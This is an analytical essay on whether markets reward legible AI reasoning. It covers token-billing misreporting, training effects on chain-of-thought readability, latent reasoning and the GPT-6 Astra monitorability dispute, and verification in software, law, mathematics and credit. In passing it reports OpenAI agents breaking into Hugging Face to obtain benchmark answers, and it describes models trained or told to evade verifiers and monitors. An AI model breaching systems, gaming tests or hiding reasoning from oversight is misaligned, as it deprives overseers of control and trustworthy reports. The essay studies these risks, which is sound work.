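The cost of generation depends on what the model actually did, so a provider can raise its revenue by reporting more tokens without raising that cost. Misreporting is therefore profitable as long as it costs little to do.

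Competition can make this worse. Suppose an honest company charges $10 per million tokens, so the 3,300-token reply costs 3.3 cents. A dishonest rival running the same model advertises $8 and reports 4,125 tokens for the same reply. It also collects 3.3 cents, but it looks 20 percent cheaper and attracts customers who choose by price, as buyers in the laboratory markets often did. Customers could catch it by comparing total bills for the same work, but reasoning models vary so much in how many tokens they use that a moderate difference might not look suspicious.

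Artola Velasco and colleagues considered whether it would help to require companies to publish the probability that their models gave to each token. Many models choose only from the most likely tokens, up to a total probability p, so a customer could challenge any split containing a token that the model would never have chosen. The researchers prove that finding the longest split that would pass this test is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

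A dishonest company can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that divides a few tokens, checks whether the result is plausible and reports the true split if it isn't. They tried it on replies to 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena. For a small Llama model, it inflated the bill by up to 11.2 percent when p was 0.99, 1.8 percent when p was 0.95 and 0.28 percent when p was 0.90. In many cases, the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the program. The program worked only at settings that make a model's word choices unusually varied, as people might want for creative writing. At ordinary settings, publishing the probabilities would apparently protect customers fairly well.

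The remedy that Artola Velasco and colleagues propose is to charge by the character. Their reasoning starts from the requirement that a company should never gain by reporting a different split. Every split of the same text must then cost the same. One possible split gives each character its own token, so if the price of a reply is the sum of its tokens' prices, it must equal the sum of its characters' prices. With one price for all characters, the rule becomes

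price = (price per character) × (number of characters).

Among pricing rules that add up token prices and treat all characters alike, only charging per character removes the incentive to overreport tokens. To keep its average profit margin, a company would multiply its old price per token by its average number of tokens per character. If tokens average four characters, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. "Damascus" then costs the same whether the company reports two tokens or four. The company would earn less on text that needs many tokens for few characters, because its computing costs still depend on tokens.

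Charging by the character works because customers can count the characters themselves. They can't count the characters in hidden reasoning, so a company could inflate that count as easily as a token count. Artola Velasco and colleagues mention work by Sun and colleagues on auditing companies for padded reasoning, and a proposal by Saig and colleagues to tie payment to performance. An auditor could inspect reasoning traces without publishing them, which would protect customers from inflated bills and keep the company's secrets.

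Charging only for the visible answer would also stop a company from padding the hidden part of the bill. But the company would then earn nothing extra for longer reasoning while still paying to run it, so it would be tempted to cut the reasoning short, as it is under a flat subscription. Charging by the token instead tempts the company to let the model think for longer than the question requires.

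## Does the race for performance make reasoning harder to read?

However a company charges for reasoning, its models have to generate every word while the customer waits, and few customers read the reasoning. A company that competes on accuracy, speed and price will change how its models reason whenever that improves one of the three. Those changes may make the reasoning more or less legible, even if nobody at the company wants it to be hard to read.

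### Rewarding only the answer

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. They made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less heavily optimised solutions.

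Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used the same method to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. They wanted to know whether the model used its reasoning and whether anyone else could use that reasoning too.

For the first question, they cut a trace off after k tokens and made the model answer at once. They recorded p_k, the probability that it gave the answer it would reach with the full trace of T tokens. Their score is

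causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A score near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote anything.

For the second question, they deleted the answer from the trace and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, infer it from what remained, once with the original question and once without. If the two answers match, the trace counts as sufficient. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with some of its steps missing.

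Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and intersections that a reader could recompute. On a matrix-rearrangement task, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

The difference seems to depend on whether the model needs its written reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it to reason first, or better. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. A reward for correct answers therefore tends to preserve the reasoning steps a model needs, and a stronger model presumably needs fewer.

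### Charging the model for length

Developers can also penalise length directly, and the savings can be large. Across the 12 open models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, the average output ranged from 686 to 5,716 tokens per problem. At $10 per million tokens, each problem would cost between about 0.7 and 5.7 cents.

A simple reward with a length penalty is

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens),

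where λ is the penalty per token. Suppose λ is 0.0001. A 60-token step then costs 0.006, so training favours keeping it only if it raises the model's chance of a correct answer by more than 0.6 percentage points. A model that can reliably divide the homeowner's $6,000 fee by her $2,000 annual saving without writing the division down will learn to leave it out. She loses a line she could have checked, and the formula doesn't count that loss.

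A mild length penalty might still help her, since long traces are often repetitive. It becomes a problem once the repetition is gone and it starts removing reasoning steps.

### Do more accurate models write less legible traces?

Roytburg and colleagues used a score they call transfer utility to measure the steps that go missing. The score reflects how much a trace helps a weaker model finish the same problem. They collected 84,396 traces on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions, and used only problems that all the large models had answered correctly.

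The researchers split each trace into sentences and gave a weak model progressively longer opening parts, up to the full trace. Each time, the model had up to 1,024 tokens to continue the reasoning, and the researchers recorded whether it reached the correct answer. They averaged its accuracy over points from 2 to 100 percent of the way through the trace, and then over two weak models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B.

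Suppose a weak model is right 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time after seeing a quarter, half, three quarters and all of a strong model's traces. The strong model's transfer utility is the average of these figures, 60 percent. If the strong model skips intermediate steps, the figures might be 30, 30, 30 and 90 percent, which would lower the average to 45 percent.

A trace that gives away the answer in its first sentence would also score well. The researchers therefore recalculated the scores using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, and the rankings stayed similar. They also measured how evenly the weak model's first successes were spread along the trace. These successes tended to be less evenly spread for models with high transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.51.

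According to the paper's abstract, the highest-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. The rankings support only half of that.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
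| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranks second to last in transfer utility. But Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking is third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 is close behind on both. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, apparently calculated from each model's results on each set of questions. The overall ranks in the table give a correlation of only about −0.17, which rises to about 0.27 without OpenAI's two models. The paper's narrow margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, can't reflect how much the result might change with a different dozen models.

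The link with length is much clearer. The six models with the shortest traces are also the six with the lowest transfer utility. This suggests that pressure to be brief harms readability more than pressure to be accurate, at least for this kind of reader. However, adjusting for length barely changed the correlation with accuracy, to −0.37, so brevity may not be the whole explanation. Small models also benefit from long traces that a person would give up on.

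The researchers also had small models check whether traces were right or wrong, since finishing a problem is different from finding a mistake. On mathematics, the checkers' warnings were much more reliable for models with high transfer utility. The researchers scored the checkers from 0 to 1, rewarding both catching wrong traces and avoiding false alarms. On planted errors, the checkers scored 0.93 for Kimi's traces and 0.83 for GPT-OSS-120B's. On naturally occurring errors, the scores were 0.80 and 0.47. The second comparison is less fair because the models failed on different problems, but the mistakes of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, seem to have been unusually hard for a small checker to judge.

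Reward models might counteract this if they gave higher scores to legible reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models on 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, so that correctness couldn't affect the comparison. The correlation between reward and transfer utility ranged from −0.09 to +0.02. A company that trained on these scores would neither reward nor punish this kind of legibility.

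### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make legibility part of the reward. Their method, a prover-verifier game, pairs a strong model with a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much compute. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The strong model then trains as a "helpful" prover, which tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as a "sneaky" prover, which tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then retrains with these solutions included, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

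If the verifier scored a solution above average for that problem, a helpful prover earned the score when the solution was correct and lost the same amount when it was wrong. A sneaky prover earned the score for a wrong solution and lost it for a correct one. Any solution that scored below average earned −1, even if it was correct. A helpful prover therefore had to get the answer right and convince a much weaker verifier.

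Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people under the same 45-second limit judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, whose style came from human-written mathematics. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although the researchers warn that this part of the human study may have had design flaws. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and the solutions were hard to read with one as large as the prover.

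*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover reached 60 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent from training on answers alone, and kept only about half of the accuracy gain from that training.

A customer could rationally accept a tax that large. Suppose, as before, that acting on a wrong answer costs her $200 and that a $3 check catches 80 percent of errors. If she relies on the 80 percent model without checking, she loses an average of $40 per answer. If she checks the 60 percent model, she misses 8 errors in 100 answers, so her average cost is $19. That leaves out the nuisance of having no answer when she catches an error, which would happen about a third of the time. But if the unchecked model were wrong 1 percent of the time and the checked one 2 percent, they would cost her $2 and $3.80 per answer. So the trade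 becomes harder to justify as models improve, at least when the stakes are modest. In both cases, the unchecked model would have the higher published accuracy score.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the trade-off by splitting the work between two models. A solver trains only to get answers right, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a weak verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer. Convincing the verifier raises the translator's reward when that answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong.

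| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But the ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the accuracy gain in Kim and Lee's version, compared with half in OpenAI's, so theirs may have been a weak baseline. They also used small, old models and didn't test whether people could check the translations. That test matters because Palod and colleagues found that an explanation written after the fact can be persuasive without helping anyone check. Running a second model also costs money, although a company could offer the translation only to customers who ask for it.

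A single reasoning model can divide the work in a similar way by thinking in a messy trace and then writing a clear solution. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested this separation. If it works, a company can sell legible answers without giving up much accuracy, even if the trace is unreadable.

Others have tried to make traces more informative through training. Yu and colleagues added their two measures to the reward for correct answers. The traces became more sufficient and more important to the answer, while accuracy matched that of ordinary training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a trace for carrying information about the model's output. In a model that had learned to compress its traces, this stage made them more informative again. These results suggest that at least part of the legibility tax comes from how developers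 train models and isn't an unavoidable result of making them accurate.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

A more radical way to save words is to let the model reason without writing them. At each step, a language model calculates a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and uses them to choose the next token, which becomes input for the next step. Much of the information in the internal state doesn't fit into one token.

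In December 2024, researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". During its reasoning, a Coconut model can feed its internal state back in as its next input without producing a token, so these steps leave no text to read. The state can represent several possible next steps at once, which helped on logic puzzles that required planning. On school arithmetic, Coconut used fewer steps than written reasoning but was less accurate.

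Recurrent depth is a less drastic approach, in which the model runs its calculations through the same layers several times before choosing each token. In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues described a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The model still writes text, but it can do more computation before each token, so it has less need to write intermediate notes. Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that reusing layers also gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. This makes recurrent depth commercially attractive even to a company that would prefer readable traces.

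Models may also write out less of their reasoning even if no one designs them to. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more it can later accomplish without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they become more intelligent. If so, the progress customers pay for makes written reasoning less necessary.

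### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

These concerns became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In a statement quoted by Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI said that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it took the decline seriously. According to OpenAI's safety report, the findings come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to avoid detection. They are therefore weak evidence of how readable Astra's reasoning is in ordinary use.

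Two days before the release, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that Astra used recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the model seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI disputed *The Information*'s report, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). The company said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this wasn't intentional.

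OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If a problem takes 1,000 calculations in sequence and a model can do 100 of them per token, the model has to write at least ten tokens. A model with twice the depth would still have to write at least five. Pachocki's figure is therefore a good reason to doubt that Astra does all its reasoning internally. But it compares Astra with a model from 2023, not with Sol, and the tokens a model has to write don't need to be ones a person could follow. Hashim also points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence.

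Pachocki said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If other companies believe that OpenAI gained performance by giving up readable reasoning, they may feel they have to do the same. Customers are poorly placed to stop them. They can compare scores, speed and price, but OpenAI shows only summaries of its traces, so they can't tell whether the reasoning itself has become harder to read.

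OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows what the company expected customers to notice. It advertises a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and says Astra completes computer tasks in about 47 percent less time than Sol. It also promotes the model's alignment. A testimonial about Devin, an AI software engineer that uses Astra, praises testing videos that are easier to follow. So at least one business customer noticed clearer output, even though the model's traces had become harder to monitor.

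Pachocki and Greenblatt had signed the same warning a year earlier, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about forty researchers from the leading companies and elsewhere, called readable reasoning a useful but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. That may be hard to do in a competitive market, since a company that turns down a faster design puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same.

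### What keeps reasoning in words

The strongest reason to expect written reasoning to last is that models still need it. Even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one pass, so they have to write down intermediate results. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the reasoning became more important and more informative on the tasks where training helped most. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Astra has weakened that assessment but not reversed it, since OpenAI still found that the model struggled to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

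A model that needs to write out its reasoning will produce text that it can use itself, but the text will stay readable to people only if someone wants to read it. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get answers right, it wrote more as training went on, and people still couldn't follow what it wrote.

AI companies want to read their models' reasoning because it helps them find out what went wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark test, researchers reconstructed much of the incident from the agents' messages and reasoning traces. Outside developers also use traces to diagnose errors. Google's customers, for example, used them to see where a model had misread a prompt. Readable traces also make it cheaper to have a small model check a large one or learn from it.

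OpenAI calls keeping its models' reasoning traces monitorable a core research goal. Pachocki told reporters that one option was to make models more verbose, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The extra words would cost money to generate, and the model may not need them to answer. They would make the reasoning easier for OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems to read, but customers who saw only a summary might notice only a slower or more expensive answer.

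## Which buyers pay for work they can check?

Some customers have more reason than the homeowner to want work they can check. A court can fine a lawyer for citing a case that doesn't exist, and a software company can test a program thousands of times for very little money. Demand for checkable work should be strongest where errors are expensive or checks are cheap. But these buyers may be satisfied with a reliable check that doesn't require them to read the model's reasoning, and a company can sell them one without making that reasoning clearer.

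### Software: running the code instead of reading it

Developers can run a program, test it automatically and look at a diff, which shows only the lines that changed. Reviewers have less to read with a diff, but they may think they don't need to read the code if it passes its tests.

In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that Sonar published in January 2026, 96 percent didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits from such worries, and coding models have improved a lot since the survey. Still, the gap suggests that many developers who don't fully trust the code don't consider all of it worth checking.

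That may be sensible. Suppose 5 percent of an AI's changes to a program are wrong, each mistake costs $200, and automatic tests catch 80 percent of the mistakes. Making the code easier to read can then save at most $2 more per change, by helping people catch the mistakes the tests miss. On a payment system where a mistake costs $10,000, it could save up to $100 per change, and careful reading would be much easier to justify.

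Tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models failed to write any valid test for 87 percent of the defects studied. Their tests caught 47 percent of the rest, or about 6 percent of all the defects. Today's models presumably do much better, but a model that misunderstands what a program is for may repeat the mistake in its tests.

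A failed test shows a developer that something is wrong, but not always why. The developers who protested when Google replaced Gemini's reasoning traces with summaries had mostly used the traces to diagnose such failures. A company that has to modify a program for years also needs code its staff can understand, even if every test passes today. Developers therefore seem to want readable work more for repairs and maintenance than for deciding whether to accept an answer.

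### Law: a real case that doesn't support the claim

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025, courts around the world had dealt with hundreds of similar incidents. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, so they have a strong reason to pay for answers they can check. Legal publishers sell them research tools that link each answer to its sources.

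A link lets a lawyer confirm in seconds that a case exists, but she has to read the case to find out whether it supports the answer. LexisNexis had advertised its linked citations as free of hallucinations (invented material). In 2024, researchers at Stanford tested its tool and others with about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a real source that didn't support it. About 17 percent of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with about 33 percent for a rival tool from Westlaw and 43 percent for GPT-4 without a legal database.

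Both products have changed since, so these aren't current error rates. But they show why a lawyer shouldn't treat a working link as a completed check. They also show the value of independent testing, since a single customer would have trouble estimating a tool's error rate from her own questions.

Law firms pay for these tools, but the price includes access to a large legal database and a faster way to search it. A firm might buy the product for those reasons even if its lawyers seldom opened the links.

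### Finance: reasons for someone else to read

A buyer may also need an explanation to pass on to someone else. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that turns down an applicant has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, "failed to reach a qualifying score" is not a sufficient reason. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must come from factors the system scored.

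If a lender used a model to reject the homeowner's refinancing application, it would therefore have to tell her which factors counted against her. The lender would find it hard to adopt a model that gave no usable reasons, even a very accurate one. Without this law, her wish for an explanation would have little effect on the market, because she doesn't choose the lender's model.

The law requires some faithfulness, because the stated reasons must reflect what the system scored, but not full legibility. A list of factors might help the homeowner notice that the lender had recorded a debt she never owed, but she couldn't tell from it whether the model had weighted each factor sensibly.

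### Mathematics: certain but not yet understood

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis separates the desire for a dependable check from the desire for an explanation. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after confirming that

- the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis;
- the code compiled;
- the code proved that exact statement; and
- several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

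Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. None of these tests required anyone to follow the argument.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second, independently written checker examined about 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results without finding an error. At MIT, Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this checker needed less than half an hour for the full proof.

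Claude had helped to produce the proof, and both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool. In the checks, Claude only helped to run programs that apply fixed rules, and other people can rerun those programs without it. Its involvement in both steps would be worrying if it were judging whether the argument was convincing.

A person still has to read what the computer proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A short Lean version can look correct but be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the false version as a well-formed statement, but nobody will be able to prove it.

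A mismatch is more serious when the code proves something true but different from the paper's claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a customer who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the formal statement, so nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines to know what it proved. Other statements are much harder to read. The AI company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

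A business that buys formally verified software may never need to read the proof, but someone has to read the specification, which describes what the program is supposed to do. If the specification leaves out a security requirement, the proof gives no assurance about it. Formal proof can greatly reduce how much people need to read, but the specification still has to be legible.

Mathematicians also kept working on the proof after they knew it was correct. Within five days, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten it in a compact form of about 76,000 lines. They also released a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein had meanwhile begun a guide in the style of ordinary mathematics, with help from three AI systems. The computer check was complete, but this explanation was at an early stage, and its 265-page draft of 22 November still relied on 13 unproved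 hypotheses.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics because it is consistent and reliably supports science. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand but thinks distilling its ideas will take years.

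On the day the Lean proof appeared, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written by hand for the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Masullo had written the draft for people to read, so they could look for errors without first translating it into code.

### Asking the author to explain

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further and requires each paper submitted for 2027 to have a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI now lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and the organisers worry that such authors couldn't answer basic questions at the conference.

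STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a talk of 20 to 30 minutes by an author who is visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The paper must contain every claim and proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

This is good evidence that the organisers want more than correct results, and that they accept considerable extra work to get it. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If the 99 committee members divided up the videos and watched each one once, they would each spend six to eight hours watching.

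However, the organisers want the author to understand the work, which is different from wanting the model's reasoning to be readable. An author might understand it from a clear trace, or after weeks of work on an obscure one. A recording is also an imperfect test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an AI's explanation and viewers can't ask questions.

STOC doesn't buy papers, and most businesses lack some of a conference's reasons for wanting explanations. A bank with a formally verified payment system would presumably pay mainly for the guarantee and for code its staff can maintain, since it doesn't need its engineers to give talks about the proof.

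### Can a promise to pay replace readable work?

Bauer argues that AI has made thorough work a weaker sign of quality. A thorough legal memo used to take a skilled person many hours, so it was some evidence of skill. Once a model can produce a convincing one for almost nothing, clients need another way to recognise good providers.

A provider can promise to pay if the work fails. This costs careless providers more than careful ones, because careless ones have to pay more often. Liability had the strongest effect in the laboratory markets for credence goods, but Bauer points out that in practice the client has to prove that the work failed, the provider has to have enough money to pay, and a court has to enforce the promise.

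Let v be the client's loss and θ the chance that the client can prove the failure. To cover the loss on average, the provider must promise at least v/θ. It can't credibly promise more than C, the amount it could actually pay, and courts often refuse to enforce a promised payment far above the real loss. If they enforce up to m times the loss, the promise works only if

v/θ ≤ the smaller of C and mv.

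The chance of proving a failure depends partly on who reviews the work. Bauer writes it as

θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ),

where θ₀ is the chance with an independent reviewer, κ is the share of errors that different models have in common, and ξ measures how far the reviewer relies on the same model as the provider. If a firm uses a model to write a contract and the client uses the same model to review it, both may overlook the same mistake.

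If the loss is $100,000 and an independent reviewer could prove a failure 80 percent of the time, the provider has to promise to pay $125,000. If 60 percent of errors are also common to different models and ξ is 0.4, the chance of proving a failure falls to about 61 percent, and the promise has to rise to about $164,000. The table uses Bauer's central estimates of what courts would enforce and assumes that the provider has enough money to pay.

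| Where the contract applies | Largest enforceable promise | Enough with an independent reviewer ($125,000)? | Enough with a partly shared model ($164,000)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $100,000 | No | No |
| Austria | $150,000 | Yes | No |
| England | $300,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, negotiated between businesses | $1,000,000 | Yes | Yes |

These estimates are rough. Bauer considers anything from 1.2 to 4 times the loss plausible for England, and careful drafting may avoid the limit there altogether. The 60 percent figure comes from a comparison of how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. They would have agreed about a third of the time by chance, and agreement was only 42 percent on another set of questions.

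In the example, even perfect records would raise a client's chance of proving a failure to only 76 percent, because the reviewer would still miss some of the errors its model shares with the provider's. Bauer therefore recommends rules that keep the two models separate. Shared errors also give clients a reason to value legible reasoning, because a person who can follow the work may notice an error that similar models share.

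Legibility also becomes more valuable when the promise of compensation falls short. In Bauer's model, the client cares more about the provider's skill as compensation becomes harder to obtain.

### Insurance and the size of the job

For large jobs, the main limit is usually the provider's money, much of which comes from insurance. In one of Bauer's examples, a firm with 20 million in cover handles a legal matter worth 10 million. With the partly shared reviewer, the firm would have to promise about 16.4 million, which it could afford. If its insurer excluded AI-related losses, the firm might be able to pay only 15 percent of that 20 million, or 3 million.

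Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Standard wording for the exclusion became available in January 2026, and by the spring several large insurers had filed to adopt it or their own version. When Bauer applied the loss of cover to six kinds of work in four countries, the number of combinations in which money was the main limit rose from 3 to 11 out of 24. With ξ at 0.4, the number in which the promise still worked fell from 12 to 4.

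That is probably too pessimistic for now. The new standard wording applies to general liability policies, while professional indemnity policies usually cover mistakes in advice. At least one insurer, W.R. Berkley, also has an AI exclusion for professional policies, but insurers don't have to attach exclusions to every policy. The 15 percent is Bauer's assumption, and at 25 percent the promise would still work in 10 combinations. Bauer runs a compliance firm and may gain from concern about such risks, but discloses this and describes the figures as a calibration, not estimates from data.

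Insurers could in principle become demanding buyers of legible AI. An insurer that pays for a firm's mistakes has a reason to ask how the firm checks its work, and it could offer lower premiums to firms that keep readable records. But an insurer that excludes AI from its cover doesn't have to find out which firms deserve lower premiums. Some insurers, including Munich Re and members of the Lloyd's market, now sell separate AI cover, but the limits are typically between $10 million and $25 million per risk.

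Bauer doesn't apply the argument to compilation, formal proof or other fixed checks, because a proof checker doesn't share a language model's blind spots. A provider could offer a much safer guarantee on a formally verified program than on legal advice, if the guarantee covers only what the specification states.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has two rules about explanations. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the business using it, which the Act calls the deployer, to interpret its output. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and known risks. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

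The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and creditworthiness. A bank that used AI to assess a European homeowner's loan application could have to give her an explanation under Article 86. That duty would not ordinarily apply to a company whose general chatbot advised her to refinance. Neither the list nor Article 86 requires companies to publish raw reasoning traces.

In July 2026, the EU changed the dates through amendments called the AI Omnibus. The table takes its date for Article 13 from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and its date for Article 86 from the amended *Article 113*.

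| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 13, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, for most of the listed uses | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |

The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to be in force already. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those delayed. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also generally exempts high-risk systems on the market before the delayed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. These provisions suggest that Article 86 will give people little practical help before December 2027.

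The two rules are meant to work together. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, explains that the deployer answers requests from affected people, and the supplier has to give it the information it needs to do so. A bank that must answer these requests has a reason to prefer a supplier whose system produces usable reasons. The exemption weakens that incentive for a while, because a supplier can avoid Article 13 by selling a credit-scoring system before the deadline and leaving its design unchanged.

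The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also makes producers strictly liable for defective software from December 2026, so an injured person won't have to prove negligence. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, if necessary in an understandable form, which gives companies a reason to keep records that people can follow. But the directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so a European homeowner couldn't use it to recover $2,000 lost on a bad refinancing decision.

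### Do required explanations become a formality?

A company can meet a duty to explain without helping anyone check its work. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant had moved too recently. The regulation's sample notice includes a checklist of common reasons. Under Article 86, a bank could have a model write a fluent justification after each decision. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, that kind of explanation was the most popular and the most misleading.

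Bauer gives a more general reason for doubt. If a bad company can produce the required documents as easily as a good one, customers can't use them to tell the two apart. This problem is serious for general statements about a company's procedures but less serious for independently measured error rates, because a company with worse results can't truthfully report the same figure.

A regulator could therefore test explanations instead of just requiring them. It could show people a mix of sound and faulty decisions and measure how many faulty ones they catch with and without the explanation. The test would also have to count false alarms. A regulator that prescribed a standard template without testing it could easily make checking harder, as the filled-in template did in the planted-error experiment by Lim and colleagues.

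Even a brief, formal reason can help if it refers to something the reader knows. If the lender rejects the homeowner because it wrongly recorded a missed payment, a few words on a checklist are enough for her to dispute the rejection. But the checklist won't reveal the mistake if the lender recorded her income correctly and its model gave that income too little weight.
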